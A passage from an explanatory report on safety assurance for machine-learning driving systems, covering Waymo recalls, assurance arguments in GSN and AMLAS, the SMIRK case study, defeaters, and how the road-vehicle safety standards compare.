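The correction did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

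The car had stopped correctly, and the fallback then caused a violation. A team that uses remote assistance assumes that the person assisting will see the scene clearly and answer correctly, and this assumption needs monitoring like any other. For instance, the car could have asked a second person before overriding its decision to stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

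### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars that could do the same on faster roads. The car met the AMLAS claim about noticing the problem but not the one about responding acceptably.

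WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews had already pulled another empty Waymo car from high water in the same city on 4 April. The chronology in the recall filing starts on 20 April, so it's unclear whether Waymo regarded the first event as the same fault. On the day of the second event, the company narrowed its operational design domain as an interim remedy, with better software to follow. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places where fast roads might flood.

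Driving into closed motorway lanes was a harder problem to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' recognition of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some of these cases, the software may have recognised the roadworks but prioritised avoiding other hazards.

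Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so an assumption that fails for one can fail for many others before anyone reacts. Waymo stopped motorway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and changed the software to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when uncertain. It began returning to motorways on 25 June.

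By November, further incidents had led California to bar Waymo from motorways in the state. The company halted motorway operations nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes, with the remedy still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A second recall filed at the same time followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. The plausibility rule from AMLAS, that a person who disappears behind an obstacle is still there, applied here to the officer's instructions as well as to the officer.

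### Sorting the failures

The validation triangle asks whether a failed assumption concerned the purpose, the context or the realisation. For these cases, each corner offers an answer:

| Case | Purpose | Context | Realisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | A one-second delay is a fair price for fewer false alarms | People cross at crossings, and the operator watches the road | The software can follow a person whose class keeps changing |
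| Cruise | After a crash, the car should clear the road | Nobody is under the car | The software can tell a frontal impact from a side impact |
| School buses | Keeping out of a bus's way never conflicts with waiting for it | A remote assistant answers correctly | A new prediction method leaves other features unchanged |
| Flooded road | Slowing down for deep water is enough | Cars will rarely meet deep water on fast roads | Detecting the water leads to a safe response |
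| Closed lanes | Other hazards matter more than staying out of roadworks | The cars know about planned closures | The software recognises signs and cones |

Some of these assumptions are inferred from what the companies later changed, since nobody publishes what the developers believed. The Tempe case is perhaps the clearest, because the NTSB established that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. That is an assumption about context, but a tracker that kept its history might have saved Herzberg despite it, so an engineer could reasonably classify the case under realisation.

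Poddey and colleagues would expect this overlap, but it weakens the triangle as an explanation. If any accident fits any corner, sorting it afterwards provides little evidence about whether the theory is right. Sorting seems more useful for choosing a remedy. Waymo first dealt with floods by shrinking the context, which took a day, and dealt with school buses by changing the priority of its goals. In both the school-bus and the closed-lane cases, more incidents followed the first remedy, which suggests that the first explanation was incomplete.

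A case from Santa Monica, California, may not belong in the table. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The company said the child had minor injuries. If the car had no room to stop, its behaviour would not have violated the city car's safety goal. But NHTSA notes that this happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Many drivers would slow down in such a street before seeing a child run out. If society expects the same of a driverless car, the written purpose has to include it, and the car has to recognise that kind of street.

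## Building the assurance argument

An assurance argument sets out which results support which safety claims, and what else has to be true for that support to hold. By the time the city car is ready for approval, its team has requirements, data logs, test results and monitoring plans that could fill thousands of pages. Without an argument connecting them, an assessor who reads them all may still not know how they support the safety claims.

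### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim that needs support, such as "the detector meets its safety requirement". A strategy explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. Engineers keep breaking claims down until evidence can support each one directly. Context statements explain what a claim refers to, such as which car and which streets. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but does not itself support.

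A small argument for the city car's detector might contain these elements:

| Label | Type | Statement | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | In service, the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian encounter in 200 | |
| C1 | Context | The braking function may fail in one encounter in 100, and the detector may cause half of these failures | G1 |
| C2 | Context | City streets, up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, dry or rain | G1 |
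| C3 | Context | This network with these weights, this camera and this chip | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The limit of one in 200 follows correctly from the car's safety goal | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about the requirement, the data, the test and the installed component | G1 |
| G2 | Claim | If the boxes meet the written requirement, the car can stop in time | S1 |
| E1 | Evidence | Simulated braking with deliberately worsened boxes | G2 |
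| G3 | Claim | The test encounters resemble those on the road in everything that affects the detector | S1 |
| E2 | Evidence | A comparison of light, weather and clothing in the test images and on the street | G3 |
| G4 | Claim | The detector misses fewer than one in 200 encounters like those in the test | S1 |
| E3 | Evidence | 950 independent encounters with at most one miss | G4 |
| G5 | Claim | The detector works in the car as it did in the test | S1 |
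| E4 | Evidence | Timing measurements on the car's chip and runs on a test track | G5 |

The first three context statements are the corners of the validation triangle: C1 gives the purpose, C2 the context and C3 the realisation. (GSN uses the word "context" for any background information, so all three count as context there.)

G3 is the weak point because its evidence covers only light, weather and clothing. If umbrellas also affect the detector, G3 may be false, but the diagram would look the same.

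### Patterns in AMLAS

A safety case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. AMLAS has one for each of its six stages, and a team finishes a stage by filling in its pattern.

The pattern for stage 1 starts with the claim that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. Hawkins and colleagues attach four documents as context: the allocated requirements and the descriptions of the environment, the system and the component. These fit the triangle well, with the requirements as purpose, the environment as context, and the system and component descriptions as realisation. The pattern also includes an assumption like A1. Its strategy then splits the argument into one branch about how the team developed the component and another about how the team deployed it.

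A pattern makes it harder for the team to forget a whole branch of the argument, such as the one about data, but it doesn't show whether what they write in the blanks is true.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Most manufacturers keep their safety cases private. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, however, Markus Borg and nine colleagues from Swedish companies and research institutes published the whole argument for the learned component of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake for pedestrians on country roads. They also published the code and the images. They believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not write the method.

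SMIRK's developers deliberately chose almost ideal operating conditions. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even for this small domain, the developers had to produce all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

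All the images came from a driving simulator. The simulator had eight human figures, and the developers made each one cross the road or move along it in 616 ways. For objects that should not trigger braking, they used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and kept a different woman, a boy and a construction worker for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped train the model led this verification.

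The detector is YOLOv5s, a ready-made network with about 7.5 million parameters. The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the part of the image around a detected pedestrian and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder is best at reconstructing images like those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. If the error is above a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The developers wanted the monitor because they judged that a driver could do little about needless braking but could still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed.

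The verification used 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

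The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the system was also fast enough.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the component meets every requirement, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, whereas the paper's results table uses a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, neither version meets every requirement, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the detector with the monitor misses people in too many sequences.

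The monitor has other serious drawbacks. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were misses of men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The autoencoder had learned from three adults in ordinary clothes, so it may have rejected him because of his work clothes. SMIRK also keeps rejecting anything the monitor has rejected once, so a single mistaken rejection could stop it from braking for him at all.

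The detector was also weak at detecting pedestrians who were only partly in the picture, which the averages do not show. On its own, it missed them in 165 of 1,031 images (16%). It did much better with children, although its training data included none. Even with the monitor, it correctly detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres.

The developers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, and again with small random changes. SMIRK braked every time. In the original 25 it avoided all but two collisions, and in those two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 scenarios with the simple shapes, it never braked. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were independent samples of real encounters, the true rate of failing to brake could be as high as 6%.

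The developers report several limits. The simulated scenes vary little apart from the clouds, so the network saw very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results. Because industry partners were worried about liability, the developers removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The developers also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The word "safe" in the paper's title therefore refers only to use in a simulator, and even there it depends on which limit applies.

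### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim in the argument might be false or its support too weak. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the wind might be much rougher higher up. Engineers use fault trees to find events that lead to a hazard, whereas they search for defeaters to find weaknesses in the argument.

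Philosophers call a defeater rebutting if it directly contradicts a claim. Finding that the city car's fleet misses one encounter in 100 would rebut G1. An undercutting defeater weakens the evidence's support for a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true. For instance, if testers filmed all 950 encounters on three drives, the encounters are not independent, so E3 supports G4 less strongly than it seemed to, although the detector might still be good enough.

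Gohar and colleagues find that engineers often document defeaters poorly. They derive 16 criteria for a good record from 46 papers and their own experience, and turn these into a one-page form called the Defeater Card. The card records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters, and how the team dealt with it. It also keeps rejected objections, which could help when the city car's team retrains the detector two years later and nobody remembers why an earlier engineer dismissed a concern about umbrellas.

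### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to a framework they call Assurance 2.0. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they report that assurance cases have served traditional systems well but work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They therefore ask developers to search actively for defeaters and to write counterclaims and whole counter-cases against their own argument.

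The framework also limits the kinds of step an argument may take. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list five, which the city car can illustrate:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific. "The detector is good enough" becomes "it misses fewer than one encounter in 200".
- Substitution replaces a claim with another that can stand in for it, such as a claim about test encounters for one about encounters on the road.
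- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as S1 does.
- Calculation derives a claim by arithmetic, such as the bound on the miss rate from the number of encounters.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a measurement, such as the test log.

A side claim states why a step is legitimate. In the city car's argument, G3 is the side claim that justifies the substitution, but it is drawn next to G4 as if it were one more part of the whole. Drawing it as a side claim would make it much more obvious that everything depends on it.

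Developers have to respond to every defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they can defeat it, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. If somebody objects that the city car's detector might miss people with umbrellas, the team can show by testing that it does not, retrain the detector, or decide that the remaining risk is small enough. But neither Assurance 2.0 nor the validation triangle gives a threshold for "small enough", and Assurance 2.0 leaves this to the people who apply it.

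The aim is an indefeasible argument, which means that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence in such an argument cannot be reduced to a single measurement. For a car in an open context, an argument seems to be indefeasible only temporarily at best, since one that was sound before electric scooters appeared could fail a year later.

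Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the driving-software company Wayve, adapt Assurance 2.0 to cars that a single neural network drives end to end. They think the framework lacks a systematic way to make sure that an argument covers everything. They divide development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the time after release) and each phase into steps. For each step, they consider six categories borrowed from factory quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Engineers enter the results in spreadsheets, and software is meant to draw the diagrams from them.

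For the labelling of the city car's images, the heading "method" would lead someone to check the instructions given to the people who drew the boxes. They might notice that the instructions mention only "people on foot", which would help. But someone who had never thought of wheelchair users could read the same instructions and find nothing wrong. The headings show the team where to look, so "complete" can only mean that the team considered every heading.

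### Defeaters from language models

Finding good objections takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models to find them. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 defeaters that a 2024 study generated for two real assurance cases, one for an adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A typical defeater is that nobody has analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's learned component, so engineers might not foresee its failures.

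Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a flaw, whether it located the flaw in the argument, and whether it gave a good reason. Each expert gave the top score to about two-thirds of the reasons or more, but they often disagreed about which reasons deserved it. For the cruise control, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 reasons, about as many as chance would produce given how generously both scored. They agreed better on the other two points, though never strongly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their results ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

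Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean that it always matched the human scores. The program could save time, but it does not settle the cases on which experts disagree, because it did not learn from them. The scores also measure how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, while an assessor would rather know whether it is true and whether the developers had missed it. Since the defeaters date from 2024, the results are also weak evidence of what current models can do.

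### Who argues against the car?

Critics object that a safety case encourages its writers to look for confirming evidence. The manufacturer, which wants to sell the car, starts from the claim that the car is safe and looks for evidence to support it. The argument diagram looks finished once every claim has some evidence under it, and it has no obvious place for contrary evidence. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the diagram only after making their decisions, to document them.

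SMIRK suggests that this can happen even to careful people with no product to sell. The change from 1% to 3% may be a slip, but it favoured the conclusion in the title, and neither the separate testers nor the paper's reviewers corrected it.

One reply is to have an outsider assess the argument, since an outsider has less reason to want the car to pass and may know of failures in similar systems. But an assessor who sees only the manufacturer's documents will have trouble finding what those documents leave out, such as the missing wheelchair users. Assessors also disagree, as the two experts did about the defeaters, so a manufacturer that can choose its assessor might choose a lenient one.

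Another reply is to make developers write down their doubts, as Assurance 2.0 does. The diagram then has a place for contrary evidence, and leaving it empty looks suspicious. However, a team can fill it with weak objections it knows it can answer. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters let developers game an audit and project false confidence. Their card makes this harder by showing who raised the objections and which ones the team dismissed.

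There seems to be little experimental evidence on whether safety cases lead to better decisions. SMIRK's developers evaluated their safety case in workshops and through peer review, and Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their cards for later. Researchers could test this by planting a known flaw in a system's documents, giving some assessors a structured argument and others the same evidence without one, and counting how many in each group find the flaw. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the support for safety cases is mostly the plausible idea that people find mistakes more easily in reasoning that is written down.

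### Driving models that take instructions

SimLingo is a research model that combines vision, language and action. It receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language, drives a simulated car and comments on what it is doing. It has no separate pedestrian detector, so its assurance argument cannot include a claim like G4 about that component.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN patterns for such models. One is for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. An instruction to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly when someone is standing behind the car, so the same instruction can fall under either pattern.

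The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Context statements restrict the claim to the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. The argument addresses perception only by claiming that the system as a whole processes the camera's information properly. As with the city car's end-to-end successor, there is no separate limit on perception to test that claim against.

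Yu and colleagues add the claim about accepting safe instructions because a car that refused them would collect too many penalty points on the way to its destination. This makes the simulator's scoring part of the car's purpose. A better reason is that a model that refused every instruction would also refuse to stop when a passenger had seen a child.

Most of the evidence is still missing. The case study gives neither a required nor a measured rate for rejecting dangerous instructions. An assessor would want to know how often SimLingo reverses towards a person when told to, whether its camera can see behind the car at all, and whether rewording the instruction changes the result. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions to future work. Their procedure also has the analyst search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims but has no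 step for finding evidence against them, a practice that critics of safety cases object to.

Other end-to-end driving models have a similar problem. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for their safety consists mostly of benchmark results. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that corrects a trained driving model's commands according to explicit traffic-safety rules. In a test with rare situations, the guard reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, but the benchmark's driving score stayed the same. A safety case that relied on this score would therefore have shown no safety benefit from the guard. The guard depends on the model's signals about the scene, so it would probably not protect a pedestrian the model had failed to detect.

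## How the road-vehicle standards compare

ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 all give manufacturers guidance on what a safety argument should cover, but each leaves out something that another covers. The table compares them by the corners of the validation triangle. It shows what developers must have before using each standard, what they must then do, and where the standard helps them.

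| Standard | Aspect | Developers start with | They have to | The standard helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Purpose | A function that is safe if it works as described | Set safety goals, each with an ASIL | Rating hazards |
| | Context | Driving situations that analysts can list | Rate how likely each situation is | Little beyond the rating |
| | Realisation | Requirements precise enough to check | Correct every known error | Hardware faults and hand-written software |
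| ISO 21448 | Purpose | A first description of the function | Show that the function is safe even without faults | Choosing an acceptance criterion |
| | Context | A first version of the ODD | Look for triggering conditions, including unforeseen ones | Analysing and testing scenarios |
| | Realisation | A system protected against faults under ISO 26262 | Reduce insufficiencies until the risk is acceptable | Improving the design in rounds |
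| ISO/PAS 8800 | Purpose | Safety requirements on the AI system | Refine them into requirements on the model | The refinement |
| | Context | The vehicle's ODD | Derive data requirements from the safety requirements | Managing datasets from planning to maintenance |
| | Realisation | A vehicle design that includes the AI system | Argue from evidence that the AI system is safe enough | Choosing design measures, tests and metrics |
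| UL 4600 | Purpose | The manufacturer's own definition of acceptable risk | Argue in a safety case that the product meets it | Lists of points to address |
| | Context | The manufacturer's ODD | Argue that the product can cope with it and with leaving it | Lists of conditions that teams overlook |
| | Realisation | Any technology | Support every claim with evidence, also after release | Lists of known pitfalls |

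### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers cases where a function departs from its description, and assumes that the description itself is safe. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the paper on BMW's Level 3 system, illustrates this with potholes. If the description does not require an automated car to slow down for bad roads, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned under the standard. Analysts following the standard therefore derive no safety requirement for potholes, and engineers build no protection against them.

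Poddey and colleagues read the standard more generously in 2019. Its definition of a malfunction includes unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". If design intent means what people really wanted, hitting the pothole is a malfunction. On this reading, ISO 26262 already covers the whole validation problem but supports only part of the solution. Developers must get an adequate understanding of the function and its surroundings from elsewhere, and the standard then helps them a good deal with everything they can verify. The two readings make little practical difference to the team with the pothole, since neither would have led it to think of potholes.

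Werling and colleagues see a more serious limitation in ISO 26262's expectation that developers resolve every error they find. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate each one's distance to within 1 metre. Intensive testing of today's perception systems will always turn up cases that violate this requirement. Developers can make such cases rarer but can't guarantee there will be none.

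Likewise, the city car's detector can miss one person in 950 test encounters and still meet its limit of one miss in 200, but under ISO 26262 that miss is an error to correct. The standard accepts failure rates for hardware, because electronic parts fail at random, but not for a network that runs exactly as built and still misses a person.

### Which software methods fit a learned component

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) checked how much of the standard's 2011 first edition would work for machine learning. The standard's software part lists 75 techniques and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. Of these, 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. Salay et al. assumed that people would still program the architecture and looked at how the 34 unit-level techniques would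 apply to a learned unit.

Some techniques work unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box. Testers can try boundary values on a neural network as easily as on a program. They can also inject faults by cutting connections or randomly changing weights. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together. About 40% of the techniques do not apply, such as the rule against using the same variable name for different things, which has no counterpart in a trained network.

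Most of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower ASILs, so they help least where the danger is greatest. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should require the intent of a technique instead of its details. For instance, the rule about variable names exists to make a program clearer to reviewers, so the standard could require any accepted way of making the implementation clearer. A year later, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* adapted each requirement in the software part and proposed new ones to fill gaps.

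These results are now mostly of historical interest, because a second edition of ISO 26262 replaced the first in 2018 and other documents now address several of the recommendations. Salay and colleagues wanted rules for specifying training data, which ISO/PAS 8800 now provides. They also wanted the definition of a hazard to include harm without any malfunction, such as when a driver grows complacent. ISO 21448 covers part of this under foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800 also has an annex analysing the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another on how to identify software units inside a neural network.

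Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end networks because such a network has no stable units for an assessor to examine. Even if someone finds parts with separate functions inside it, training on slightly different data can rearrange them. Companies such as Wayve have built end-to-end systems anyway. The objection still applies to these systems, so their assessors have to rely more on tests of the whole car.

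### ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when nothing is broken. The insufficiency behind such a hazard may lie in the specification or in the system's performance. A scenario may be known or unknown to the developers, and it may be hazardous or not. They try to reduce the hazardous scenarios of both kinds by going through the same steps repeatedly:

1. They describe the function and the system.
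2. They identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. They look for insufficiencies and for the conditions that trigger them.
4. If the risk is too high, they change the design or restrict the function, and go back to step 1.
5. They test the scenarios they know, then look for hazardous ones that nobody has listed.
6. After release, they monitor the vehicles and start again if they find something new.

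In the city car example, the team might find in step 3 that the detector has trouble detecting people in dark coats at dusk. If the team adds a radar, it has to repeat the analysis, because the radar might make the car brake needlessly for gully covers.

A hazard enters this loop more easily than it gets an ASIL, because entry depends only on severity and controllability, not on how often the situation occurs. Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis of a hands-off motorway function works the same way. For example, a potentially fatal hazard (S3) in a very rare situation (E1) that drivers can normally control (C2) gets no ASIL under ISO 26262 but still needs examination under ISO 21448.

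Developers can choose among several principles for the acceptance criterion. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with an existing one. A positive risk balance means the system prevents more harm than it causes. Under ALARP, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". MEM, or minimal endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the lowest rate at which people die anyway.

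The choice between a positive risk balance and ALARP can change whether a system is judged acceptable. Suppose the automatic brakes in all the city cars prevent 20 deaths a year and cause one through needless braking. The risk balance is positive, so the manufacturer could stop there. Under ALARP, it would still have to prevent the one death if it could do so at a reasonable cost.

### What Poddey and colleagues thought of it

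In 2019, Poddey and colleagues worked from an early version of ISO 21448, a preliminary specification. They approved of its iterative refinement, which ISO 26262 lacked. In terms of their three circles, this process helps to move a system from region 4, where a monitor can reveal the error, to region 1, where the system behaves as expected and acceptably. The process is also meant to deal with region 5, where only an accident reveals the error, but they found little support for doing so.

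They also warned against collecting triggering events for their own sake. Dark coats at dusk, grey coats against wet asphalt and black trousers in an underpass are different triggering conditions, but they may all stem from a single insufficiency, trouble with low contrast. A team that understands the insufficiency can predict some new conditions before anyone gets hurt, while one that treats each condition separately will keep finding more.

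The 2022 edition addresses several criticisms of the early version, which was aimed only at driver assistance up to Level 2, where the driver supervises the car at all times. According to ISO, the standard now applies to automation levels 1 to 5. Poddey and colleagues had wanted validation to continue after release, and Werling and colleagues confirm that the feedback loops now extend into operation through field monitoring. The early version also used the term "functional insufficiency" without defining it, and the term now covers weaknesses in the specification as well as in performance.

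Progress on the hardest part is less clear. Salem and colleagues observed that the standard does not tell developers how to specify safe behaviour. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to break down a vehicle's risk limit into error rates for its parts. They note that it does no more than mention stochastic simulation and sensitivity analysis, the methods they used for this. The 2019 judgement therefore still holds to some extent, because the standard describes the problem well but developers have to find much of the solution elsewhere.

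### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems with AI in ordinary production vehicles, except mopeds. It extends both older standards, adapting ISO 26262 for faults in the AI system and building on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as AI that an engine controller uses to run more efficiently. ISO 21448 doesn't apply in that case because the controller does not need to understand the car's surroundings.

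The specification covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the function itself, so a monitor like SMIRK's autoencoder would fall within its scope. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some simple AI techniques. The specification excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside object detector, but developers have to consider how such AI interacts with the AI in the car.

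The lifecycle starts with the assurance argument and the safety requirements. Work on the data and the model follows, then verification, validation and monitoring during operation. Starting with the argument is sensible because the team learns early which evidence it will need. If the team modifies the AI system, someone has to approve it again before it goes back into use.

Datasets have their own lifecycle of requirements, design, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers have to link each safety requirement to the data requirements that serve it, in both directions. If the city car's requirements mention wheelchair users, a reviewer can follow the link and check whether the images include any, but the links don't show who is missing from the requirements themselves.

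The document also covers confidence in the software tools used for training. These tools do not run in the car, but they can introduce errors into the weights. The document includes an example structure for the assurance argument and guidance on how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning.

Ullrich and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2024 and found that automotive AI standards lagged behind general AI standards in covering data and the lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared a month later and addresses both at length.

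ISO/PAS 8800 does not fix the weakness that Werling and colleagues see in the older standards, because it assumes that the AI component already has a verifiable target. For the city car, that target is a limit of one missed encounter in 200. ISO 26262 would have given the team an ASIL but no such rate. Under ISO 21448, the team would have set a limit for the whole vehicle, with little guidance on dividing it among components. ISO/PAS 8800 helps the team refine the detector's limit once they have one. A team could therefore follow all three standards without anyone deriving the limit on which the detector's approval depends.

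*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers how to assure that a language model in a car acts in line with human values and responds quickly enough, using delayed steering as the hazard. It finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and that neither this specification nor ISO 21448 offers complete solutions for language models. A carmaker that buys a model from another company may also have no access to the model's internal workings, which makes much of the evidence for assurance hard to obtain.

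### UL 4600

UL 4600 centres on a safety case, which the manufacturer must write for the whole product and have independently assessed. The American safety organisation UL published it in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, so the city car falls outside its scope. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular technology.

It helps mainly by listing points that the safety case has to address, along with pitfalls from earlier projects. This partly makes up for the weakness in Poddey and colleagues' stopping rule, because a list brings in ideas from people outside the team. But a list can contain only what its writers thought of, and a team under time pressure may be tempted to give every point a short, confident answer.

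UL 4600 extends assurance beyond release through the safety performance indicators described earlier, but it gives less detail than the ISO documents on how to produce the evidence. A manufacturer can therefore use the standards together, for instance by developing hardware under ISO 26262 and citing the results in its UL 4600 safety case.

### One battery, two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, by researchers at the Swedish research institute RISE, shows how two of the standards can each cover part of one system. A neural network estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery. In the worst case, the battery overheats uncontrollably (thermal runaway) and releases gas into the passenger compartment. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the estimate does not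 depend on cameras or radar.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained network inside it. ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function around the AI system and any ordinary code, including code that prepares the network's inputs. ISO 26262 also covers a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block the network's estimate when thermal runaway is a danger.

To divide the work, the researchers took ISO 26262's list of typical sensor failures: out-of-range values, constant offsets, signals stuck at one value and oscillations. They assigned each of the standard's measures against these failures to the monitor or the network. For the network, the team still has to show that the car can detect unusual behaviour during operation, that known test patterns give the expected output, and that the system responds properly to invalid inputs.

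The researchers then tested how faulty inputs affect an existing network of this kind. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number, in which some bits determine the number's size and others its digits. In each run, the researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge and compared the network's estimates with those it made from correct data. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 combinations.

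Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in current and temperature. Some faults had an effect only at certain charge levels. When the eleventh bit of the voltage was fixed at 1, large errors began once the charge fell below about 44%, so a short test with a nearly full battery would have missed them. The inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and this bit is already 1 for values from 0.5 upwards, so the fault doesn't change those values. However, it turns a value of 0.4 into 1.6.

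The size of an input error was a poor guide to its effect. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature more than the other inputs, but the temperature error changed the charge estimate least. A team could not have predicted this without running the network, because nobody chose how much weight it gives each input.

Ordinary code could catch some of these faults. A value of 1.6 is outside the permitted range, so a one-line check would reject it. But holding the third bit at 0 turns 0.8 into almost 0, which is inside the range. The monitor might not help either if it gets its voltage from the same faulty sensor as the network.

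The experiment has other limits. The network's training data contained only six discharge cycles and no charging, although overcharging is the main danger. The researchers measured the size of the errors but did not separate underestimates from overestimates, and only underestimates lead to overcharging. They left testing the monitor to future work, so the safety argument still lacks evidence for the part of the design it most depends on.

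### Why the division works for driver assistance

The battery example is easy to divide because a simple monitor can, in principle, detect the worst danger. Driver assistance often has the same advantage. Werling and colleagues describe a system that keeps a car in its lane. If the system suddenly steered with full force, a driver with both hands on the wheel could not hold the car, so preventing this is an ASIL D requirement. A few lines of ordinary code can meet this requirement by limiting the steering force, without any camera or neural network.

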